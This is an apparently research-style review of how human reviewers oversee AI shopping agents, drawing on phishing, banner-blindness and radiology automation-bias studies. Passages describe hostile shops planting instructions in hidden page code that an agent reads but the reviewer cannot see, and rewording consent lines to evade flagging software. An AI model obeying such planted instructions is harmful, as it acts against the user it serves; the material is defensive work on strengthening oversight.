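Suppose the chance of finding a fault after *t* seconds follows the search law from factory inspection, 1 − exp(−*t*/τ), with τ equal to five seconds in every region, and that the reviewer recognises any fault they find. The rates in the table then correspond to about 11.5 seconds on the order summary, 6 on the delivery form, 2.6 on the product details and half a second on the margin. The reviewer could close the gap without taking longer by dividing the same 21 seconds equally, which would catch about 64% of faults in every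 region.

| How the reviewer spends 21 seconds | Accidental faults caught | Faults caught in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Present habits | 66% | 10% |
| The best division for accidental faults | 68% | 21% |
| Equal time everywhere | 64% | 64% |

Spending equal time on each region lowers the reviewer's catch rate by two percentage points for accidental faults and raises it by 54 for faults that somebody has put in the margin. Reviewers who do this catch more faults overall than they do with their present habits once about 3% of all faults are deliberate ones in the margin. The middle row shows the risk of tuning a review window on accidents alone. It has the best average of the three, but the reviewer still misses about four in five faults in the margin.

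### Inspectors and patrols

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources chooses where to look and an opponent chooses where to break the rules. The inspector's safest plan is to leave no place where breaking the rules works especially well. If a fault does the same harm everywhere, the inspector should make the chance of detection as equal as possible across locations. If harm varies, the inspector should try to equalise the harm multiplied by the chance of a miss, so a checkbox that shares someone's address deserves more attention than one that signs them up for a newsletter.

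On a single page, a reviewer would usually catch more faults by dividing the time equally among regions than by choosing one at random. Random choice would make the reviewer unpredictable, as it does for guards who vary their rounds so that nobody can learn when a door is unwatched. But a reviewer who spent all 21 seconds on one randomly chosen region would catch 98% of the faults there and none elsewhere, or about 25% of faults wherever the shop put them. Dividing the time equally gives 64%, because the first few seconds in a region catch many more faults than the last few.

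Random choice makes more sense when the reviewer can't usefully divide their time. If they can check only five of an agent's 100 finished orders, choosing the five at random means no type of order is sure to escape inspection. Software should choose them, since people tend to fall into patterns when they try to choose at random.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The 10% figure applies if the shop knows which of the four regions has the lowest detection rate. If the shop picked a region at random, the average detection rate would be 52.5%.

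The 64% figure is fragile too, because small print takes longer to check than a large total. If τ were ten seconds in the margin and five elsewhere, a reviewer who spent equal time on each region would catch only 40% of faults in the margin. To catch the same share everywhere, the reviewer would have to spend twice as long on the margin as on each of the other regions, and would then catch 56% in every region.

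The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise any problem they find. If only 30% of them would, reviewers using equal time would catch the box just 19% of the time. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because the shop chooses the consent line's wording as well as its position.

Equal attention is also a good defence only when the reviewer has enough time to cover the whole area. If the reviewer had to spread the same 21 seconds over 40 similar regions instead of four, across a long page and several tabs, they would catch about 10% of faults in each.

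### What phishing studies found

In phishing, a fraudster imitates a trusted organisation to get people to hand over passwords or card details. The comparison is useful because the fraudster controls the page but not the browser frame around it. That frame includes the address bar and has traditionally shown a lock icon for encrypted connections. The shop and the agent company divide the reviewer's screen in much the same way, with the shop controlling the page and the agent company controlling the area around it.

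In *Gathering evidence*, Whalen and Inkpen (2005) used eye tracking to see which of these security indicators people used. People commonly looked at the lock but rarely used the certificate information behind it, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in. A reviewer who did the same would stop checking just as the agent got access to the account.

More people notice a larger indicator, but some still miss it. In *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008) had 28 people look up prices on seven mock shopping sites. None of them noticed a small clickable area that Firefox was about to add beside the address to show who had verified the site. Fifteen noticed the researchers' own version, a bigger white button with up to three green lights, but nobody clicked on it and only three used it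 in their decisions. One comment was "I didn't even think to look up there". The 15 people who looked at any security indicator spent 8.75% of their time looking at the browser's frame, compared with 3.5% for the other 13.

Eleven people looked at an indicator during every task. They rated their willingness to buy at 3.41 out of 10 on sites without a certificate and 5.95 on sites with the strictest kind. The other participants' ratings did not differ significantly. So the people who looked used what they saw. But none of the sites was fraudulent, so the experiment couldn't test whether looking protected anyone.

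In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) told 21 people to judge whether each of 24 websites was genuine, and 14 of the sites were fake. People took 87 seconds per site on average and caught only 53% of the fakes. They spent 85% of their viewing time on the page's content and 6% on the parts of the browser frame that could have helped them, such as the address and the lock icon.

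People who spent more of their time on the frame judged more sites correctly (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation was weaker (0.40) for time on the parts of the frame that carried security information, although one might expect it to be stronger if reading those parts were what helped. The link may partly arise because people who are careful in general look at the frame more, but with 21 participants, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

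Looking in the right place was often not enough to detect a fake site. Every participant looked at the address bar at some point, but only three noticed that their own university's name was misspelled there. The participant who paid most attention to the lock accepted all but one of the fake bank sites. Most of those sites had a lock, which shows that the connection is encrypted but doesn't show that the site is genuine. Three participants looked the sites up in a search engine and compared the results. They averaged 22.3 correct answers out of 24, the best of anyone, by using evidence that the page's author didn't control.

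### People who weren't expecting a fraud

Participants in Alsharnouby and colleagues' study knew that some sites were fake, but a reviewer at a checkout usually doesn't have that warning. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) asked 115 students and staff to deal with an inbox of 20 or 30 emails, without telling them that four were phishing. On average, participants fell for about 2.7 of the four.

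The eye tracker worked for 78 of the participants. Those who looked at the sender's details for at least two seconds in more of the phishing emails tended to fall for fewer of them (correlation −0.36). Looking at the real web address after clicking a link made no detectable difference (0.06). Participants checked the address before clicking only twice, and both times they reported the email.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that attention to the sender can reduce the risk. That may be right, but people who are already suspicious are more likely to check the sender, and the study can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of suspicion.

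The two results point to different kinds of error. When participants explained afterwards why they had been fooled, they mentioned trusting the sender 94 times, but they had looked at the sender's details for more than two seconds in only 10 of those cases. Many of these seem close to search errors, since people had barely looked at the evidence. By contrast, many people looked at the web address and still typed in their password, which is more like a decision error. Highlighting the sender's details might help, but people need an explanation of the web address.

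Newer studies make gaze look less useful as a measure of safety. In *Eyes on phishing emails*, Ribeiro, Guedes and Cardoso (2024) found that 70 people looked longer at the sender's details in phishing emails than in genuine ones. But *The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) reports that these participants' gaze measures did not correlate significantly with how accurately they identified the emails.

*The Geometry of Suspicion* also reports an experiment in which 30 people judged 106 emails. They made more fixations on the phishing emails they missed than on the ones they caught (an average of 62 against 49) and spent longer on them (15.0 seconds against 11.8). This is probably because convincing fakes take longer to judge and fool more people, not because looking longer causes misses.

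The same experiment measured how evenly people spread their fixations. The researchers divided the average distance from each fixation to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the fixations had fallen at random in the same area. A ratio above 1 means the fixations were more evenly spaced than chance. The average ratio was 1.03 for phishing emails that people caught and 0.95 for genuine emails that they wrongly suspected. It was also below 1 for missed phishing emails, but not reliably.

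The researchers interpret the higher figure as a broader search. But they drew the area around each person's own fixations, so someone who looked evenly at one corner of an email and ignored the rest could also score above 1. The index measures spacing more than coverage, so a company couldn't use it to show that a reviewer had checked the whole page.

Frequent eye movement isn't a sign of caution, either. In *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making*, Xu and Rajivan (2026) had 48 students deal with 50 emails each, again without mentioning phishing. The more often students' eyes jumped around an email, the more likely they were to choose to reply to it. That result covers both genuine and fraudulent emails, so the students may have read more of the emails that interested them.

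### Learning to ignore the margin

Over decades, web users have learned to skip adverts, a habit researchers named "banner blindness" in 1998. It also applies to text adverts. *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people searching a page missed information in text adverts more often when the adverts were on the right-hand side than at the top. In a later experiment, *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, people tended to ignore such adverts even when the adverts would have helped with the task. Swapping the left and right sides of the page didn't eliminate the habit.

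If people treat the right-hand edge of a checkout page the same way, many users will neglect the same region. Users could also skip the agent company's own warning if it is a coloured box in the margin, because it may look like an advert.

"Blindness" is too strong a word, though, because much of the early evidence came from memory tests, and people can look at an advert and forget it. Eye-tracking experiments have found that most visitors to a website look at its adverts at least once. *Does banner advertising still capture attention?* (Simonetti and Bigne, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which people recognised from about 20% to 65% of the banners they had seen. The low end is no better than guessing, since people in one of those studies also "recognised" 20% of banners they had never been shown.

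Simonetti and Bigne tested whether people's task affects how much they look at banners. They put three banners inside a sports article and had 100 people read it, then return to the same page and choose one link to click. People largely disregarded the banners while reading and looked at them more when choosing a link. Everyone read the article first, so some of the extra attention may have come from having nothing left to read. Still, the result fits the other evidence that people neglect whatever their task doesn't require, and a reviewer checking the price is more like someone reading the article than someone choosing a link.

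These studies are about adverts, which people have good reason to ignore. A consent box beside the order button doesn't look like an advert, so banner blindness is weak evidence that anyone would overlook it.

### How an agent and a person read the same page

The shop or the stranger may also be targeting the agent. Some agents work from screenshots, while others read the code behind the page. Tang and colleagues point out that neither method resembles human attention. An agent that reads code tends to take items in the order they appear in the code, regardless of how prominent they are on screen.

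An agent that reads the page's code can therefore read a line of small grey text as easily as the main heading, while a person may never look at it. The code can also include text that the browser isn't displaying, such as descriptions of pictures for blind users or the contents of a closed menu. An instruction planted there could influence the agent without the reviewer seeing it, even if they looked at every part of the screen.

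People may also respond to screen elements that agents ignore or miss. A countdown clock might hurry a person but have no effect on an agent. Tang and colleagues also suggest that agents may overlook a faint opt-out link that a person would find and understand. They made this point as part of their case for running the dark-pattern experiment, not as a finding from it, and agents have improved since.

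An innocent-looking page is therefore weak evidence that the agent has read nothing harmful. Spreading attention more evenly over the page would help a reviewer catch the ticked box but might not help with a planted instruction. The reviewer has a better chance of noticing what the agent does next. If an agent that is supposed to be finding a restaurant asks to open the user's email, the request appears in the company's own prompt, where the stranger can't choose its position. The user still has to read the prompt, which the approval experiments suggest is far from certain.

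### Does an attacker need gaze data?

Phishing researchers who apply gaze recordings do so to protect people. Abdrabou, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails*, recorded the gaze and mouse movements of 39 people sorting emails at home. Both differed between phishing and genuine emails, in ways that depended on the type of email. The researchers suggest that security software could detect these differences even when the person hasn't noticed anything wrong. *Email Reading Behavior-Informed Model to Predict Phishing Susceptibility* describes a model that used gaze patterns to predict whether people would fall for a phishing email, with up to 88.75% accuracy in a study of 25 people.

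This work doesn't establish whether any attacker has used gaze recordings or saliency maps, and an attacker who had would have little reason to publish it. A shop would struggle to get live recordings because it would need access to the customer's camera or eye tracker, but it could run a saliency model with only a screenshot.

Attackers probably don't need either. Zhuo and colleagues wrote their phishing emails using a language model and public information about a university club, and most of the emails fooled most people. Shops were using pre-ticked boxes long before anyone had a heat map of a checkout page. A shop can also count how many customers leave a box ticked, which measures whether the box works more directly than gaze data would.

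The invented checkout gives a rough estimate of how much a hostile shop would gain from knowing where people look. A shop that chose a region at random would face a detection rate of 52.5%. If it knew only which two regions people read least and picked between them at random, the rate would be 25%, and with perfect knowledge it would be 10%. Any web designer already knows which two regions people read least, and that knowledge accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction.

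The argument is weaker for unfamiliar screens. Nobody has decades of experience with agent review windows, so general habits may be a poor guide to what people neglect there. A saliency model could rank the regions of thousands of pages with little computation. It might rank the least-viewed regions badly, but a hostile party can fail many times, while the user at the checkout may have to catch the one fault that matters.

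A company therefore gains little by keeping its gaze maps secret. It is safer to assume that others can guess the weakest region, and to judge a review window by how often people catch faults in that region as well as by the average catch rate across the window.

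## Marking where to look, and what happens when the marks are wrong

A company that knows its users neglect the edge of the checkout page could add a cue, which is a mark, highlight or warning that shows the reviewer where to look. For example, software might scan each page and draw an orange outline around anything risky, such as the ticked box.

Outlining the box can fail in several ways. The software may miss the box or outline something harmless, the user may mistake the outline for an advert, or the user may read the text inside and see no harm in it. Marks can also make people less careful about unmarked areas. Most of the evidence for this last effect comes from radiology.

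### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a scan for patterns that resemble disease and marks them, and the radiologist decides whether each mark matters. US regulators approved it for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for scans read with CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

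Marks can help people find what they would otherwise miss. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women who had been given the all-clear but developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists found the cancer in 32.2% of readings without marks and 42.1% with them, although the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. With marks, they also wanted to recall more of the healthy women for tests (23.9%, up from 16.9%).

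Trafton Drew, whose group ran the gorilla experiment, also studied the targets that the software leaves unmarked. In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they searched for a target in a mottled image. For some of them, marks appeared on 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items. In the first of two experiments, the marks improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than when there were no marks, and they looked at less of the image.

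In the second experiment, the marks showed what an item was rather than where the target might be. People again looked at less of the image, but the marks neither helped overall nor significantly increased misses of unmarked targets. Searching less is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't always lead to significantly more misses.

Radiologists in ordinary hospitals did not find more cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD). Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 US examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6%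 without.

The study did not assign scans to the two groups at random, so the clinics that used CAD may have differed in other ways, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result for the 107. But they explain why a benefit would be hard to get. On the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so a radiologist would have to dismiss thousands of marks and still take the right one seriously.

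### Newer software and the radiologist's gaze

AI-supported screening has since produced much better results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with no increase in false alarms. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). However, the AI also decided which scans needed two radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks.

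In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 women's mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the women had cancer. With the support, the radiologists' overall accuracy, measured as an AUC, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4), but their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%).

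The marks didn't bring the radiologists' eyes to the cancers any sooner. This conflicts with an older study of bowel scans, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), in which marks drew radiologists to growths more quickly. The radiologists in the mammogram study already reached the cancers in about 3.4 seconds without help, which left little room for improvement. The marks seem to have given them a reason to keep looking at a place they would have looked at anyway.

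Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the software is right. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it is wrong. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

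The readers' gaze changed much less than their answers. For the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, about one fewer in 30 seconds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search effort left the cancers undetected. So small a difference seems unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not flagged them, which would be a decision error. They may also have looked in different places at nearly the same pace, which a count of fixations can't show.

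False marks did less harm. On scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%), possibly because low suspicion scores reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman's scan on which the AI had put three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this scan without AI, but only two did with it. False marks still took time. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

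The 32-point drop probably overstates the danger in everyday work. The study had only ten readers, who had little experience of working with AI and all did the unaided reading first, and the AI was wrong by design on 28 of the 60 cases. But the direction of the effect agrees with Drew's laboratory result. It also agrees with Taplin and colleagues' finding, cited by Lehman and colleagues, that radiologists were less likely to judge some visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them.

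### When the software also gives an opinion

An agent company might add a verdict, such as "low risk", to an outline. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was right for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

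Radiologists may resist bad advice better if they can see what it is based on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases. The rate fell to 17.8% when a heat map showed which part of the image had influenced the AI. A heat map centred on healthy tissue gives the radiologist a reason to doubt the advice. Similarly, "Low risk: no optional consents found" would be a more useful label than "Low risk", because the user could check it against the page.

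People don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave a second opinion after either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Their explicit job was to check another reader's answer, which may have kept them sceptical. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

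### Looking first and seeing the marks afterwards

If marks make people search less, the software could show them only after the person has searched. US regulators require this order for computer-aided detection. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order on students she had taught to recognise a few cancers. Each student viewed 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and 100 of each 1,000 contained a cancer. A red box marked 60 of those cancers correctly, was in the wrong place for 20 and was missing for the other 20.

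In the first experiment, students either saw the boxes immediately or could ask for them after giving an answer. When the boxes were optional, students asked for them on only 34% of trials, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but raised far fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Users might likewise leave an optional "check this page for me" button unused, since someone who has overlooked the ticked box has no reason to press it.

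In the second experiment, students always answered once before the boxes appeared and again afterward. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately. False alarms did not change significantly. Kunar recommends this order for all clinics.

The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks. Waiting made students more likely to miss a correctly marked cancer (11% against 6%), perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. The clearest gain was on images with the box in the wrong place, but students reported only whether there was a cancer, not where. A student who trusted a misplaced box and changed "no" to "yes" therefore got credit for a cancer they had not seen. Kunar acknowledges that the task should have asked for a location. Second answers took only half a second on average, which is too short for much of a search.

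Other results also count against relying on the order. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, raised the worry that people search less carefully if they know marks will follow. Kunar reports that their eye-tracking data supported this, since people covered less of the image on a first look when marks were coming than when they were not. In Pesapane's study, radiologists who saw the AI's wrong advice only after making a correct judgement still switched to the wrong answer in 33.9% of cases, nearly as often as others followed wrong advice that came first. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that Gommers's group is now comparing AI information shown immediately with AI information shown on request.

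### What a missing mark costs

A simple calculation shows when marks are worth having. Suppose that the user at the checkout catches 60% of faults without any marks. With marks in use, the user catches 90% of the faults that the software marks, but only 45% of those it leaves unmarked, because a page with no outline on it looks safe. These numbers are invented. If the software marks a share *m* of faults, the user catches

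0.90*m* + 0.45(1 − *m*) = 0.45 + 0.45*m*

| Share of faults marked | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|
| No marking software | 60% |
| 80% | 81% |
| One third | 60% |
| 10% | About 50% |
| None, although the user expects marks | 45% |

The marks do more good than harm if the software finds more than a third of the faults. A company that tested its software on typical agent mistakes could easily exceed that rate.

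Software that marks 80% of accidental faults can still miss every fault from a hostile shop, because the shop can reword or redraw its consent line until the software no longer marks it. Users will then catch 45% of those faults, fewer than the 60% they would have caught without the software. The shop needs to find only one version that works, and it can use that version on every customer.

The marks might still be worthwhile, because they raise the catch rate for accidents by 21 percentage points and lower it for evasive faults by 15. If all faults did the same harm, the marks would reduce harm overall until about 58% of faults were evasive. But evasive faults are deliberate and may well be more harmful. If each did ten times as much harm as an accident, the marks would stop doing so once about 12% of faults were evasive (the share *a* at which 0.21(1 − *a*) = 0.15 × 10*a*).

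Improving the software could make the worst case worse. Suppose a new version marks 95% of accidental faults, and users come to trust it so much that they catch only 30% of unmarked ones. They would then catch 87% of accidental faults, up from 81%, but only 30% of the shop's, down from 45%. There is some evidence that trust has this effect. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, found that a misleading cue led people to give up searching too soon when cues were usually right, but not when they were often wrong.

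Software can limit the damage by marking things by type instead of by how suspicious they look. If it outlined every tick box on the page, the shop couldn't avoid the outline by softening the wording. Similarly, in an experiment by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, drawing a box around every letter reduced the misses that people would otherwise repeat. But a page with forty outlines would be useless, so the rule only suits features that are few and important. The shop could still avoid the outline by getting consent through something other than a tick box.

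Telling users that the marks are fallible may also help. In laboratory searches, a strongly worded warning about the software's errors reduced people's reliance on the marks, while a milder one made no difference. The software could also indicate when its confidence is low. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system for mammograms, which its developers presented in December 2026 with a sensitivity of 93%. This could help with accidental errors, but software that a shop has fooled may well report high confidence when it is wrong.

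### Marks on an agent's screen

An agent company could add a risk label beside each step in the text panel, a highlight around part of the live page, or a warning that stops the agent before it makes a payment or sends a message. Products already pause before some consequential steps. Few studies have tested these cues directly, and no published experiment seems to have put highlights on a live agent's page and measured whether reviewers caught more planted faults, including faults without a highlight.

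The closest tests marked AI output that people were reading, not a page that an agent was operating. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code suggestions from an AI model. Some suggestions highlighted the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and others highlighted the parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would change. Highlighting the predicted changes led to faster work and more targeted edits, but highlighting the low-probability parts was no better than no highlighting.

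The easiest highlight to build for an agent is one based on its uncertainty. That highlight could miss the ticked box at the checkout because the agent never evaluated it. A highlight based on what users later regret or reverse would be more useful, but the company would first have to collect records of those regrets and reversals.

Highlights can also help ordinary shoppers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research cars with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong figures. People tended to accept the errors, but colour-coding the answers by the model's confidence helped them notice more of the wrong ones. It is unclear whether the model's confidence would still be a useful guide on a page designed to mislead the model.

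Neither experiment shows that people would notice a problem outside the highlights. In the mock shop with a chat assistant, previews of the assistant's actions made people switch less often between the chat and the shop's controls, which gives some reason for concern.

The best evidence on warnings at consequential steps comes from web browsers. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and compared warnings that blocked the fake page with one that appeared beside it. They found that 79% of the people who saw a blocking warning heeded it, while only one person heeded the other kind. So a company that wants users to consider the consent box would do better to stop the agent before it places the order than to add a coloured label to the panel, as long as it doesn't stop the agent too often.

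### Warnings that people stop noticing

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation differs from the prevalence effect, but a user who approves dozens of harmless actions in a row is exposed to both. Either could help explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

People start to habituate to security warnings quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. Polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time, held people's attention better, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

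A drop in brain activity doesn't show that people ignore a familiar warning, because they can process it with less effort and still obey it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a follow-up by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, therefore included a three-week field experiment in which people installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks went on, but the decline was smaller for warnings that varied.

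Varying a warning's appearance causes a problem on an agent's screen that it doesn't cause in the laboratory. If the company's warnings look different every time, users can't learn what a real one looks like, and a shop could more easily put a convincing imitation on its own page. The company could avoid this by varying the warning only within a part of the screen that web pages can't draw on.

A warning can also slow people down. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that kept the button inactive until the person interacted with the important text, such as by moving the mouse across it or typing it out. In one experiment, people saw many dialogs in which that text didn't matter, then one in which it did. Those who had to interact with the text were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

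This is probably the most useful result for approval prompts, because the researchers built up the habit before testing whether the design could break it. However, the habit had formed over only one session. People who had to retype a line before every purchase would also look for a way to turn the feature off, much as some Claude Code users skip its permission prompts. The delay also has to be tied to the right text, because making the user trace over the price of the bin bags would not help them notice the consent box.

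People do not ignore all warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, but about 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings. Certificate warnings are often false alarms caused by a badly configured site, so users may have learned which warnings to believe. An agent that interrupts only for real risks could keep its users' attention much longer than one that asks about everything.

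### Steering the eye without a visible mark

*Subtle Gaze Direction* (Bailey, McNamara and colleagues, 2009) introduced a way to direct people's eyes without their noticing a cue. Software attracts the eye by briefly flickering the brightness or colour of a small area away from where the person is looking. An eye tracker detects when the eyes start to move towards the area, and the software stops the flicker before they arrive, so the person sees only an ordinary part of the picture.

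Sridharan, Bailey and colleagues (2012) used this for teaching in *Subtle Gaze Manipulation for Improved Mammography Training*. They recorded an expert radiologist's gaze on a set of mammograms, then used flickers to lead novices' eyes along the same path. The guided novices located abnormalities better than an unguided group, and they remained better after the researchers switched off the flickers.

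The lasting improvement suggests that the novices had learned something about where to look and weren't just following the flicker. Reviewers could train similarly on recorded agent sessions, following the gaze of someone who knows where shops hide consent boxes. But checkout pages vary much more than breasts do, so an expert's path over one page may be a poor guide to the next. The study also tested novices soon after training, not radiologists at work.

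During a live review, the method would need an eye tracker on the user's desk and software that had already identified the region that mattered, so it would fail on the same faults as a visible outline. Reviewers also couldn't tell from a flicker what is wrong with the box. The method's one possible advantage is that people who don't notice a cue can't take its absence as a sign of safety. They might keep searching the rest of the page as carefully as before, although nobody seems to have tested this.

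## Showing what was skipped or changed, and testing the reviewer

Outlines and flickers work only if software has already picked out the right part of the page. But even when software can't recognise a fault, it can record where a reviewer has looked or what has changed on the page, and a company can plant faults to find out how many its reviewers catch.

### Mapping what the reviewer has looked at

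To build a coverage map, software divides the screen into cells and adds up how long the reviewer looks at each one. Cells below a minimum time count as unseen, and the software can tint them or show them to the reviewer just before approval. On a live page, the software has to attach each fixation to the item under the reviewer's gaze. If it records only a position on the screen, the map will be wrong as soon as the agent scrolls.

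Researchers already measure coverage this way. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists looked at 10.5% more of the lung area when boxes marked possible nodules. Larger studies of mammograms found the opposite.

The size of the cells affects what "seen" means. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) used cells of 5.7 by 4.7 degrees in some experiments. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, that is about six centimetres by five, or roughly nine times the area a person sees sharply in one fixation. On the checkout page, a glance at the corner of a button could mark the ticked box as seen. Smaller cells would help, but a tracker can be off by a centimetre, so it would often mark a very small cell as seen when the reviewer had looked at the one next to it.

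*Gaze-Aware Visualisation* (Jianu, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks which charts an analyst has viewed and recommends different ones. A tool for reviewing finished runs might do something similar without an eye tracker, by logging which screenshots the reviewer has opened and offering the rest, though the log wouldn't show whether the reviewer had read the ones they opened.

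### Whether seeing the gaps helps

Early results from radiology were encouraging. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski reported that showing radiologists a display of their own gaze improved their reading of lung nodules. These displays usually circle places where the eyes rested for a long time. According to *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition*, the circle shields the spot from distracting anatomy around it and keeps the eye's fixations closer together. This feedback sends people back to places they have already looked at, so it could help with recognition and decision errors, but not with a region they skipped.

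Later results were weaker. Donovan, Manning and Crawford, in *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, tested 40 people, from complete beginners to experienced readers of X-rays. Half saw their own gaze path for ten seconds before trying each image again, and the other half looked again without feedback. Scores in the feedback group rose by 3.3% on average, mostly because of first-year radiography students, who improved by 8.4%. Experts did not improve, and in an earlier study by the same researchers, experts had got worse at finding wrist fractures.

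Even the students' improvement may have had little to do with the feedback. First-year students who only had a second look improved by 5.3%, and each group had just five students.

Two teams then tried showing people where they hadn't looked. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) ran six experiments with 109 people, who searched for a faint shape, mostly in outdoor photographs. In some experiments, people could press a key to see a red tint over the parts they hadn't looked at. In another, a grey layer covered the picture and cleared only where they looked. In the last two, people answered, saw the ten cells out of 24 that they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer.

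Only one of the six experiments showed a benefit, and that benefit disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets. They concluded that the positive result was probably a fluke.

Peltier and Becker had 369 students search for rare targets, which appeared in one picture in ten. Some looked for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded scenes, and others for a T among Ls. The scores below are the percentage of targets found minus the percentage of false alarms.

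| Task and feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo, cells clear when looked at | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| Waldo, cells turn grey after a look | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| Waldo, cells clear automatically in reading order | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| T among Ls, cells clear when looked at | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| T among Ls, cells turn grey after a look | 32.4 | 29.0 |

When people searched pictures for Waldo, greying out the cells they had visited seems to have discouraged them from going back. They returned to 13% of cells, compared with 30% without feedback, and gave up on pictures without Waldo about ten seconds sooner. A coverage map could do the same harm on a checkout page by marking a badly worded consent line as seen, so that the user doesn't reread it.

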